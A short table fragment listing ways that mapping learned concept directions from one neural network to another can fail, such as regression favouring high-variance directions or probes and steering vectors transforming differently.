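| The map uses a cue that neither network learned | Only in transfer | Traces of the input survive in the activations |
| The map fits poorly where the concept varies | Only in transfer | The shared inputs may contain few examples of it |
| The map weakens or drops the concept | Only in transfer | Regression favours directions with high variance |
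| The analyst applies the wrong law | Only in transfer | Probes and steering vectors transform differently |
| The two directions give different answers | Only in transfer | One network may keep information that the other loses |
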